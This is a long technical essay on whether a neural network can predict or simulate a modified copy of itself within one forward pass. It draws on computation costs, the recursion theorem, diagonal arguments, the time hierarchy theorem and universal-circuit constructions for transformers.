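# Can a neural network simulate a modified copy of itself in one forward pass?

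## What a forward pass computes, and what a network might predict about itself

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network turns inputs into outputs. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks, and nearly all use a design called the transformer. A transformer goes through the same number of successive steps on every pass, however hard the question is. Can such a network work out, within a single pass, what it would answer to some other question, or what a copy of it with different weights would answer? The worry is that running the copy would take as many steps as the network has in the whole pass.

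### One pass through a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally describes the steps that follow. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through L successive layers, each with two parts.

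The first part, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and dividing by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and each position receives a mixture of the value vectors in those proportions. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, the feed-forward step, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each part adds its result to the position's existing vector.

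After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into the next token. To write more than one token, the surrounding software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again.

The network processes all positions in a given layer in parallel, but it cannot start layer 7 until it has finished layer 6. The depth, meaning the number of steps that must happen in sequence, therefore depends on the number of layers. A longer prompt requires more arithmetic but does not increase the depth.

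The weights in a forward pass are the entries of the matrices, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the vectors, queries, scores and other values that the network computes from each input, so they change with the input.

### What a pass costs

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate of how much computation a forward pass takes. In a standard layer of width d, attention has four d by d weight matrices and the feed-forward step has two d by 4d matrices, for a total of 12d² weights. A network of L layers therefore has N = 12Ld² weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026)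 still uses this figure.

For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, N is about 1.5 billion, and a forward pass takes about 3 billion operations per token. A 100-token prompt requires about 300 billion operations, still in one pass through the 48 layers.

The rule leaves out attention's work of comparing positions with one another, which grows with the length of the text. This work adds about 5 percent for the model just described on a text of 1,024 tokens. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention dominates the computation only when the number of tokens exceeds about eight times the model's width, or some 64,000 tokens at a width of 8,000. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, so for them N should count only the weights a token uses.

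Training takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token. The forward pass uses 2N of these, and the backward pass uses the other 4N because it does two matrix multiplications of the same size for each one in the forward pass. The first calculates how the error would change with each weight, and the second calculates how it would change with each activation. The second result is then used to do the same calculations for the layer below. Fine-tuning a model (training it further after it is finished) on one million tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as running it forward over three million.

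### Running on weights without reading them

A network runs on its weights but does not receive them as input. When a layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W, the next layer receives only the product Wx. This product depends on W but is far too small to list its entries. In the 48-layer example, each position carries 1,600 numbers from layer to layer, while the network has 1.5 billion weights. A network can have information about its own weights only if someone puts it in the prompt or training has somehow stored it in the weights.

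The second possibility sounds circular, as if the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. Computer science disposed of that worry long ago. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code, and in the programming language Python two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the program's own text. This works because the program uses the template twice, as instructions and as material.

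The trick also works for programs that do more than print. Lynch's MIT lecture course *Automata, Computability, and Complexity* (2010) presents the general result, called the recursion theorem. For any program that takes a program description and an input, there is a second program that takes only the input and does what the first would do if it were also given the second program's description. A program can therefore obtain its own code and do anything computable with it, including run it.

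Running a description can take far more computation than obtaining it, as two of Lynch's examples show. The first program returns 0 if its input is empty. Otherwise it obtains its own description, runs that on the input minus the first character, and adds one to the result. This computes the length of the input, and for "cat" it takes four runs, each nested inside the one before. The second program obtains its own description, runs it on the *same* input and adds one, so it never halts. Both programs obtain a complete and correct description of themselves with little computation. The theorem allows them unlimited time to run it, but a transformer stops after L layers.

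So it is possible to have a full description of a network without being able to execute it. A list of the network's weights does not include the activations that a particular question would produce. Getting those requires doing the arithmetic, at 2N operations per token, or finding a shortcut.

For neural networks even the description is hard to come by. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, tried to train a network to output its own weights. It cannot output them all at once, because a layer with A inputs and B outputs has A times B weights and only B places to put them. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) puts the obstacle more simply: every output unit needs at least one weight of its own. Chang and Lipson got around this by giving the network the coordinate of a single weight and asking for that weight's value, so that a full copy of their 20,100-weight network takes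 20,100 passes. (The connections that read in the coordinate were random and fixed, and did not count among the weights to copy.)

The copy was poor, though training cut the average error per weight from 0.067 to 0.040. A perfect solution exists, but it is the trivial one in which every weight is zero. When a network was also trained to recognize handwritten digits, it got better at recognizing digits but worse at copying. This was one small experiment, so it is weak evidence about what a large model could learn if trained for the purpose. It does suggest that a network trained for something else will not learn an accurate list of its weights by accident.

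### Four targets of self-prediction

"Predicting itself" can mean several things for a language model, and some require much more computation than others. In each case below, the model must answer in one forward pass, without first producing the output it is asked about.

| Target | An everyday prompt | Cost of finding out by running it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network's own one-pass answer to another input | "If someone asked you to name a sea animal, what would be the second letter of your answer?" | 2N per token of the other input |
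| 2. Its own answer after written reasoning | "If I let you think on paper about which of these two flats I should rent, which would you end up recommending? One word, now." | 2N per token of the input and of the reasoning |
| 3. The one-pass answer of a copy with a stated weight change | "If engineers rounded all your weights to four bits, would you still name Canberra as the capital of Australia?" | 2N per token of the input, once someone has made the change |
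| 4. The answer of a copy after a stated training run | "If we trained you tonight on these 500 customer-service emails, would your reply to 'My parcel is late' open with an apology?" | 6N per training token, then 2N per token of the input |

Researchers have tested Target 1 more directly than the other targets. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts of the form "Suppose you were asked the following", followed by a task and a question about a property of the answer, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. They asked for a property because a model can answer "What would you output?" by ignoring the preamble and doing the task. They also barred written reasoning. One mechanism they propose is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes its answer and then the property of that answer. The model would have to fit both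 the original task and this further step into the same L layers.

A correct prediction does not show that any of this happened. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time, it can score 80 percent by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues use that kind of guess as their baseline. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to predict its own behavior also changes that behavior, so a fair test has to compare the predictions with what the model does after fine-tuning, not with the earlier behavior recorded for training.

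Target 2 adds written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, to target 1. Each token of reasoning takes another pass, which can build on the text that earlier passes produced. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens goes through its layers about a thousand times in succession before it answers, and the predictor has to anticipate the outcome in one pass. Long answers raise a similar difficulty even without reasoning, since a story also takes one pass per token. The models that Binder and colleagues tested did badly at predicting properties of long answers. Software also usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs of reasoning from the same prompt may reach different answers, in which case a predictor can give only a probability.

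In target 3, the weights that make the prediction differ from the weights that produce the answer. An instruction as short as "Round every weight to four bits" fully specifies the change for anyone who has the weights and knows the rounding rule, but how far each weight moves depends on its current value, which the network does not receive as input. Binder and colleagues tested target 1, although their experiment also involved a modified model. They fine-tuned a model to change its behavior, then asked the fine-tuned model about its new behavior, so the same weights made the prediction and produced the answer. Testing target 3 would mean asking the original model about the fine-tuned one.

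For target 4, the weights after training are also unknown. The prompt supplies the training data and perhaps the procedure, but not these weights. They depend on the training trajectory, the sequence of weights the network passes through as each update starts from the result of the last one.

People forecast training runs without carrying them out, but they usually predict something coarser than a model's answer to a particular question. Kaplan and colleagues could roughly predict a model's final loss, its average error at predicting text, by extending the early part of the training curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models make similar forecasts about other models' runs. In one run, the loss was 0.625 at the time of the forecast and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone, and 0.210 when it was also given the details of the run.

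*From Data to Behavior* (2026) comes closer to target 4. It presents a method that estimates, before fine-tuning, how often a model will show a given unintended behavior afterwards. For one model and one behavior, the method predicted the change but badly underestimated it, giving an estimate of 23.2 percent when the actual rate was 63.4 percent.

### Why self-modification raises the question

Interest in targets 3 and 4 comes from theories of rational self-modification, which ask when an agent that can rewrite itself should accept a rewrite. The best-known design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines*. It starts with axioms about its own hardware and code, and changes any part of that code as soon as it proves that the change is useful. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study self-modifying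 agents more generally. Their "realistic" agent values a rewrite by considering what the rewritten agent would do and judging the resulting future by its present goals. They prove that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it starts out choosing optimally. An agent that ignores how a rewrite would change its behavior is indifferent between good and bad rewrites, and may cripple itself by accident. They conclude that a self-modifying agent "must be able to predict the consequences of such modifications". Their proofs, however, assume that the agent already knows those consequences, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. For a neural network agent, the assumption amounts to success at target 3 or target 4.

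Other researchers try to rely less on foresight. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the problem of Vingean reflection, which is how an agent can trust a more capable future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. Similarly, a person can plan the route to a new city without planning each footstep. They consider the problem largely open, with results only for limited kinds of agent. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that edits its own program, takes a more practical approach. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with an experiment, in which it builds the modified version, runs it on test tasks and checks the results. This works, but it takes all the computation needed to run the modified copy.

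## The case that a network cannot run a copy of itself within one pass

The argument against self-simulation is that one pass has too few steps. A network with 48 layers has 48 steps in a pass, and a copy of it also needs 48 steps to answer a question. To use the copy's answer, even just to report its second letter, the network needs at least one more step, and it has none left. If the copy has different weights, the network also has to obtain them, and if those weights come from a training run, it has to do the training too.

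This argument is older than large language models, and its early versions concerned agents of any kind.

### Agents that do not fit inside their own heads

Demski and Garrabrant write in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." An agent is part of the world it reasons about, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his mind, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and cannot store even one completely accurate hypothesis about it.

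The slogan is too strong if it means that nothing can contain a description of itself, since a quine does. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar concession in MIRI's essay. They write that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be too small to work out the consequences except very approximately.

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* applies this to self-improvement. His agent chooses actions by estimating their future value. A bigger computer would make those estimates more accurate, so the agent has reason to get one. But to calculate how much it would gain, it would have to run the bigger computer's computation on its present computer, which would be too slow to keep up with its environment. Hibbard instead has the agent record how much value its past actions led to and learn to predict value from that record,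 including how value rises with computing resources. He compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with the number of moves they look ahead, regularly enough that a programmer can predict an improved program's rating before building it. This method gets around the limit if the agent only needs to predict how well its successor will perform, not which actions it will take.

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) turns the point about size into a theorem. The theorem covers any finite physical system that exchanges a limited number of bits with its surroundings. The system contains measuring procedures, each of which reads some of those bits and interprets them by a fixed standard, as a person reads a length off a ruler. A procedure that reads m bits needs machinery with more than m bits of its own,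 so it cannot read enough bits to count its own parts. It therefore cannot determine its own size or complete input-output behavior. It also cannot determine those of any other procedure in the system, so adding a supervising module does not help. One corollary is that no part of a system can deliberately turn another part's procedure into a particular new one.

Two of their examples come close to targets 3 and 4. In a neural network under training, no component has access to the number of units, the full set of weights or the function the network computes. In self-editing software, the editing module cannot fully determine how an edit will change the behavior of the module it edits.

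However, the theorem limits what a system can find out by measuring itself, and a designer could give it a description instead. Fields and colleagues answer that a description would not be enough, because by Rice's theorem no general method can work out what an arbitrary program computes. That is true of programs that may run forever, but a forward pass always ends, so anyone with the weights and enough time can compute its output. Fields and colleagues also accept that systems can have models of themselves, as long as these are incomplete rules of thumb, but they don't quantify how accurate such rules can be.

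### The argument for a neural network

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) apply the argument to language models in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*. A universal Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, can run any machine from its description, including itself, but they write that language models "cannot internally execute themselves" and have to rely on estimates of their own behavior. They assume this and do not try to prove it.

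Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give two reasons to think a model cannot run a copy of itself within one pass. Its weights are orders of magnitude larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and a single pass has limited depth. They add that without these limits, by the recursion theorem, for any number T there is a program that simulates its own code for up to T steps. Because simulation takes extra steps, the program itself runs for more than T steps and simulates only the beginning of its own run.

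Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. **Budget.** A pass has L layers in sequence and about 2N operations per token.
2. **Same cost.** A copy has the same architecture, so running it takes L layers and 2N operations per token as well.
3. **No shortcut.** The only way to get the copy's answer is to run the copy.
4. **Extra work.** The network must also set up the copy and do something with its answer.
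5. **Access.** For a modified copy, the new weights must come from the prompt or from something that training has stored.

The computation budget and the premise that the copy needs as much computation as the original follow from the definitions, and the need for extra work and for access is hard to dispute. Only the premise that no shortcut exists is doubtful.

Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, offers a proof of a closely related claim, that a machine limited to T steps cannot determine whether it halts within T steps. It would need T steps to follow its own run and one more to report the result. Sung adds that a circuit of fixed depth faces the same overhead. But the proof assumes that the machine's state at step T can be reached only through all the earlier states, on the grounds that the machine is arbitrary and its structure offers no shortcut. Particular machines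 often do have structure that offers one. For example, someone who reads a program that counts to a million and stops can say what it will do without counting.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask how general the premise is. It fails for the orbits of gas planets, which Kepler's laws predict closely without following every molecule of gas. They conjecture that it usually holds for computer programs, meaning that a universal machine reproduces the outputs of most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. They tried several ways of making this precise but could not settle it. The whole argument therefore depends on a premise that is an open conjecture even for programs in general, and a trained network may not be a typical program.

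### Three counts

If there are no shortcuts, a pass can fail to run the copy because it receives too little information, has too few successive steps, or does too little arithmetic.

The first obstacle is the amount of information a prompt can hold. There are 2 to the power 8 × 10¹¹ possible networks with 100 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 8 × 10¹¹ bits, or 100 gigabytes. If the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. A million-token prompt then holds at most 1.7 × 10⁷ bits, or about 2 megabytes, so the description is about 47,000 times too long to fit.

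The gap is wider for some real models. The model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has 102.6 billion weights, a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and a window of 131,072 tokens. Its window holds about 2.3 million bits, so a description of the model at 8 bits per weight would be about 356,000 times too long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and a million-token window. If each token holds 17 bits, a description of that model would be about 376,000 times too long even at 4 bits per weight.

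These figures are for a dense change, which gives every weight a new value with no pattern. Changing only a few weights takes far fewer bits to describe. Identifying one weight out of 100 billion takes 37 bits and giving its new value takes 8, so a million-token prompt could specify arbitrary new values for about 380,000 weights. A rule such as rounding to four bits can be stated in a sentence. Training alters nearly all the weights, but the data, the procedure and the random choices together describe the result completely. Descriptions of most changes that people would want to ask about therefore fit in a prompt, but the network then has to compute the new weights from the description.

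A training run is a series of steps, and each step must update the weights before the next can start. In a 100-layer network, each step goes forward through 100 layers and back through 100, so a thousand steps take 200,000 successive layers. Answering the question afterwards takes another 100, which is all that one pass has. Even a single training step followed by an answer takes 300. Putting more examples into each step does not add to the depth, because the hardware processes them in parallel.

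This argument counts the layers the usual procedure uses, but the task may require fewer. If the 100 layers only multiplied by matrices, for example, someone could multiply the matrices together in advance and replace the whole network with one layer. Real networks include steps that prevent this, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but that does not prove that a given trained network needs all its layers. Zhang and colleagues cite TC0, a proved limit on what a single pass can compute, but that limit applies to problems whose inputs grow without bound.

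Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, so simulating training on D tokens requires the same arithmetic as 3D single-token passes. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is equivalent to about 99 trillion single-token passes, while one forward pass over a full million-token prompt is equivalent to one million.

For a small fine-tuning run, the shortage of arithmetic is much less severe. Suppose the prompt contains 500 customer-service emails of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in all. Training on them once takes as much arithmetic as 300,000 single-token passes, three times what the network uses to read them. But with eight emails per training step, the run takes 63 steps and therefore needs 12,700 successive layers, 127 times as many as a 100-layer network has. The network also cannot freely reassign its arithmetic to training,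 because a pass uses it to multiply activations by the existing weights in a set order.

The table gives the cost of reaching each of the four targets by running the copy, for a network with 100 layers.

| Target | Information to supply | Successive layers | Work in single-token passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its own one-pass answer to another input | None beyond the question | 100, plus any needed to use the answer | One per token of the question |
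| 2. Its own answer after 1,000 tokens of reasoning | None beyond the question | 100,100 | About 1,000 more than target 1 |
| 3. The answer of a copy with a stated weight change | From one sentence to 8 × 10¹¹ bits | 100, plus any needed to make the change | One per token of the question, plus the work of making the change |
| 4. The answer of a copy after 1,000 training steps on D tokens | The training data and procedure | 200,100 | 3D, plus one per token of the question |

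### A proof that does not assume the absence of shortcuts

A different argument, the diagonal argument, shows that certain self-simulators cannot exist however clever their shortcuts. Take a class of networks that answer every question with 1 for yes or 0 for no. Each network A has a description, written ⟨A⟩, that any network in the class can take as input. The class needs two abilities:

- **Flipping the output.** If one network in the class computes an answer, another computes the opposite answer.
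- **Reading one input twice.** If a network in the class takes a description and a question, another takes a single text and uses it as both.

Suppose the class contains an evaluator E that takes a question and a description of any network in the class, and returns that network's answer to the question.

1. By assumption, E(⟨A⟩, x) equals A(x) for every network A in the class and every question x.
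2. Use the description as the question too. E(⟨A⟩, ⟨A⟩) is then A's answer when its input is its own description.
3. Flip the result to get a new network F, with F(⟨A⟩) = 1 − E(⟨A⟩, ⟨A⟩). Because of the two abilities, F belongs to the class.
4. F therefore has a description of its own. With that as input, F(⟨F⟩) = 1 − E(⟨F⟩, ⟨F⟩).
5. But E is right about every network in the class, including F, so E(⟨F⟩, ⟨F⟩) = F(⟨F⟩).
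6. It follows that F(⟨F⟩) = 1 − F(⟨F⟩). If F answers 0 then it answers 1, and if it answers 1 then it answers 0.

This is impossible, so the class contains no such evaluator. A small table shows where the name "diagonal" comes from. Each row gives one network's outputs for three descriptions.

| | ⟨A⟩ | ⟨B⟩ | ⟨C⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | **1** |
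| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |

F reverses the entries in bold, so it differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third. However long the list of networks, F differs from each of them in at least one column. If the class contained an evaluator, it would also contain F, and F would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

Transformers can flip their output without any extra layers. The last step gives every possible next token a score, so swapping the weights that produce the scores for "yes" and "no" reverses the answer. The proof also doesn't need a network to read its input twice, which might take more computation because it doubles the text. Suppose E has the easier task of taking one network's description and producing that network's answer to its own description. Flipping E's output then leads to the same contradiction. So whatever the number of layers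 and the width, no transformer can do this task for every transformer of the same shape.

The proof requires that descriptions can serve as inputs. For real models they are far too long, as the count of bits showed, so the proof applies instead to an idealized transformer with the same layers and no limit on the length of its text. It also applies to a smaller class of networks with short names, as long as the flipped network is also in that class and has a name.

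In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky uses the same short argument to derive Russell's paradox, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and other famous results. He also proves that the argument works without the diagonal. It is enough to change at least one entry for each network on the list, so the evaluator could be asked about each network on a different input, and no network would need to be given its own description. He asks whether self-reference plays any real part in these results. For neural networks, at least, the difficulty comes from requiring the evaluator to be right about every network in the class, including one that reverses the evaluator's answers.

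*The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* lists seven abilities that no class of machines can have at once. Three of them are telling whether a machine would run forever on its own code, computing the result if it stops, and applying some function that changes every possible output. A network of fixed depth always stops, and it can flip its output with little computation. If the class can also take descriptions as inputs, it must lack the ability to compute the result of running a network on its own code.

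The argument also has a version for a single computer. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* contains a proof that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because its prediction cannot be the opposite of itself. If a network is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong, however many layers it has. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example in MIRI's essay, about mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road differently. In both cases the prediction affects the thing predicted, which does not happen when a network predicts its answer to a separate, ordinary question.

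### The time hierarchy theorem

Computer scientists have used the diagonal argument since the 1960s to study what extra computing time lets a machine compute. The result is the time hierarchy theorem, which Rao (2023) proves in two parts in *Lecture 3*.

Turing machines with more time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot, provided that the extra time exceeds a logarithmic factor. The proof uses a universal simulator, which is a single Turing machine that can run any other from its code. If the original takes T steps, the simulation takes about T log T, times a constant that depends on the simulated machine. Consider the task of running a machine on its own code for t steps of the simulator, then answering 1 if it has stopped with output 0, and 0 otherwise. A machine with time t can do this. Suppose a much faster machine could do it too. We can add redundant lines to that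 machine's code until the code is long enough for the simulator to finish running it. The correct answer for this code is then the opposite of the machine's answer, so the faster machine fails.

The flip is the same as in the proof about networks. The universal simulation, which has no counterpart in that proof, shows how much extra time is enough. *A Different Proof of the Time Hierarchy Theorem* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) recounts how researchers reduced that figure by finding faster simulations, though the contradiction had been available from the start. In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns needed roughly the square of the original time. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns brought this down to a logarithmic factor, and in 1982 Fürer removed the factor for machines with a fixed number of tapes. For a task of a million steps, ignoring constants, the time required fell from a trillion steps to about 20 million,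 and then to any amount that grows faster than the original.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the theorem to decision-makers who each have a time limit, with silence at the end counted as a no. Any general method for predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker takes to decide. Lloyd also claims that nobody can short-cut a decision, and that predicting one takes at least as much effort on average as making it. The proof doesn't support the claim about the average. For example, a committee that deliberates for a year and always votes no is easy to predict. Lloyd accepts that some decision-makers are always predictable.

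### What the proof leaves possible

The proof about networks shows that a simulator needs something its targets lack, but not how much of it. No 48-layer network can evaluate all 48-layer networks of its own width, but the proof doesn't rule out a 49-layer network that can. Finding the actual overhead requires building a simulator, as several researchers have done for transformers.

The proof concerns every network in a class, but someone who asks a model how its four-bit version would answer wants to know about one closely related network. Some closely related networks are easy to predict. One example is the flip, which swaps the weights for "yes" and "no" in a copy of the network and so produces a modified copy in the sense of target 3. The original can predict this copy's answer to any yes-or-no question by working out its own answer and giving the opposite, without running the copy. Other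 changes have no such simple effect, and for them it is an open question whether an estimate that takes less computation can replace the run. Krumm and Müller add that a target which one simulator can handle only step by step might be easier for another, so a target's difficulty may depend on the simulator.

The counts barely apply to Target 1, because on every pass a network already computes its own answer to the text it receives. In the earlier question about the second letter of a sea animal, the words "name a sea animal" go through the same layers and weights as they would in a direct request. The network needs no description of the copy, and it performs the usual 2N operations on each of those tokens anyway.

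The remaining constraint is depth. If a 48-layer network has computed "octopus" by layer 35, it has 13 layers left to find the letter "c", but it has none left if computing the animal takes all 48. The surrounding words also affect the activations, so the network might compute "octopus" here but output "shark" when someone asks for the animal directly. Only experiments on actual models can show how often that happens.

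## The case that one pass can run a copy if the simulator is larger

The diagonal proof rules out a network that can evaluate every network of its own shape, but it does not rule out a larger network that evaluates smaller ones. Computer scientists have known for decades how to build such evaluators for logic circuits, and since 2023 researchers have designed several for transformers. Each design needs extra layers, width or weights, and the amount determines how large a copy a real network could simulate.

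### Universal circuits

A circuit is a group of logic gates with fixed wiring and no loops, so like a forward pass, it always finishes after a set number of steps. A universal circuit takes a description of another circuit and an input for that circuit, and produces the other circuit's output. The textbook chapter *Code as data, data as code* (2019) shows how to build one from NAND gates, which take two bits and output 0 only if both are 1. These gates are enough to build any circuit.

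The description numbers the wires and lists each gate as a triple, giving its output wire and then its two input wires. The circuit that tells whether two bits differ has four gates:

```
(2, 0, 1), (3, 0, 2), (4, 1, 2), (5, 3, 4)
```

Wires 0 and 1 carry the inputs, and wire 5 carries the answer. To evaluate the circuit, we keep a table with one bit for each wire. For each triple in the list, we look up the two input bits, apply NAND and write the result in the table. If the inputs are 0 and 1, wires 2 to 5 get the values 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1, which means the input bits differ.

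The procedure is the same for every list, so a fixed circuit can carry it out. Most of the circuit's gates are used to look up entries in the table. A computer program can go straight to the entry for wire 4, but a circuit's wiring is fixed before it receives the description, so it needs gates connected to every entry. For a target with s gates, each step takes about s log s gates, and the whole universal circuit takes about s² log s. A better design replaces the table with a routing network that can connect the gates in any pattern, reducing the total to about s log s.

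No design can shrink the evaluator to s gates. Each gate has two inputs, so s gates can read at most 2s bits, and the description is longer than that. In the format above, a circuit of 1,000 gates has a description of 36,000 bits, so an evaluator needs at least 18,000 gates just to read it.

### Running a circuit at constant depth

This evaluator handles the target's gates one at a time, so a larger target needs a deeper evaluator, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. However, gates that do not depend on one another can run at the same time, so the evaluator's depth only has to grow with the target's depth, not with its number of gates.

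In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. The transformer reads the circuit as text, with a token for each gate followed by tokens for the gate's arguments, each of which points to an earlier gate or input. Two layers handle each level of the circuit:

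1. Each argument token uses attention to fetch the value of the gate it points to.
2. Each gate token uses attention to average over its arguments, which gives the fraction that are 1, and then compares this fraction with its threshold.

Suppose a gate outputs 1 if at least two of its three arguments are 1, and the arguments are 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 2/3, which meets the threshold of 2/3, so the gate outputs 1. All the gates on a level do this in parallel.

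Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that, in the other direction, a threshold circuit can reproduce any transformer with d layers, at a depth of 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where a is the depth needed to add up a list of numbers. Combining the two results gives a transformer that can run other transformers from a description. If addition took only one level, the circuit for a 48-layer target would have a depth of 531, and the transformer that evaluates it would have 1,062 layers. That is large, but it is the same for every 48-layer target. Constant depth by itself therefore does not stop a network from running another network of constant depth.

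Nobody could build this simulator for a real model because its lookup tables would be too large. The proof turns each function inside a layer into a table with a row for every possible input. The tables stay manageable only because the theorem limits each vector to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A table whose input is a vector of 1,600 numbers with 16 bits each would need 2 to the power 25,600 rows.

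Algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, do not need such tables and are closer to the arithmetic in a neural network. Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret (2025), in *AC0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove that Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds are Hard*, prove that algebraic circuits of bounded depth have a universal circuit that also has bounded depth and whose size is at most some fixed power of the target's size. The universal circuit computes whatever the target computes when its extra inputs are set to the right numbers, so these inputs play the same role as a network's weights. The theorem does not cover a whole transformer, because softmax and replacing negative numbers with zero are not additions or multiplications.

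If the target can have any depth, however, a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot simulate it. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit on a given input is called the circuit value problem. Ladner proved in 1975 that it is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This means that every problem in P can be translated into a circuit value problem with very little computation. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the circuit value problem, it could therefore solve any problem in P once it was translated. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems for which the memory needed grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P need more. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) defines intermediate versions of the circuit value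 problem, in which the depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

In targets 1 and 3, the copy has a fixed number of layers, so a deep enough simulator can run it. In target 4, each training step adds depth, so a simulator with a fixed number of layers can handle only a limited number of training steps if it simulates them one after another.

### A transformer loaded into another's embedding

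*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) gives exact sizes for a simulator that has the same number of layers and heads as the transformers it simulates and differs from them only in being wider. Heads are separate attention operations that run side by side in a layer, each with its own matrices.

The simulator's internal weights never change. Replacing its embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, changes which target it runs. For every target in the class, some embedding matrix makes the simulator's output exactly equal to the target's on every input of every length.

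The targets in the main theorem consist only of attention layers, and each layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. With H heads per layer and L layers, information can therefore reach the end of the network along H^L paths, each through one head in every layer. Along each path, the target mixes the vectors at different text positions according to the heads' attention patterns and multiplies them by the heads' value and output matrices.

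The simulator gives each path its own block of numbers in every vector. The embedding already contains the product of all the matrices along a path, so the simulator does not have to multiply by them. At each head, it keeps the blocks for paths that go through that head and sets the others to zero. Other blocks contain what it needs to compute each layer's queries and keys. All the fixed weights are 0 or 1.

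If the target's vectors have d_in numbers and its queries and keys have d numbers, the width required with two or more heads is

m = 2d(H + H² + … + H^L) + H^L d_in.

With one head there is only one path, and the required width is (L + 1) times the larger of 2d and d_in, so the width grows only linearly with the number of layers.

The smallest interesting case has two heads, three layers, and vectors, queries and keys of one number each. The simulator then needs the following blocks:

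| Purpose | Paths so far | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys in layer 1 | 1 | 1 × 2 heads × 2 = 4 |
| Queries and keys in layer 2 | 2 | 2 × 2 heads × 2 = 8 |
| Queries and keys in layer 3 | 4 | 4 × 2 heads × 2 = 16 |
| Output | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 36 |

To run a target whose vectors contain one number, the simulator needs vectors of 36 numbers. With a single head, it would need 8.

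A target of more realistic size, with 32 heads in each of 32 layers, has 32^32 or 2^160 paths, and each needs its own block. Liu and colleagues prove that any simulator of this kind must grow exponentially if it reproduces the target's attention patterns. Its width must be at least H^(L/2), even if the target's vectors contain only one number and even if the simulator is given the correct attention patterns. For this target, the minimum is 2^80, or about 10^24 numbers per token, while real models have widths in the thousands. A simulator that reached the same outputs through different attention patterns might be much smaller, but whether one exists is an open problem.

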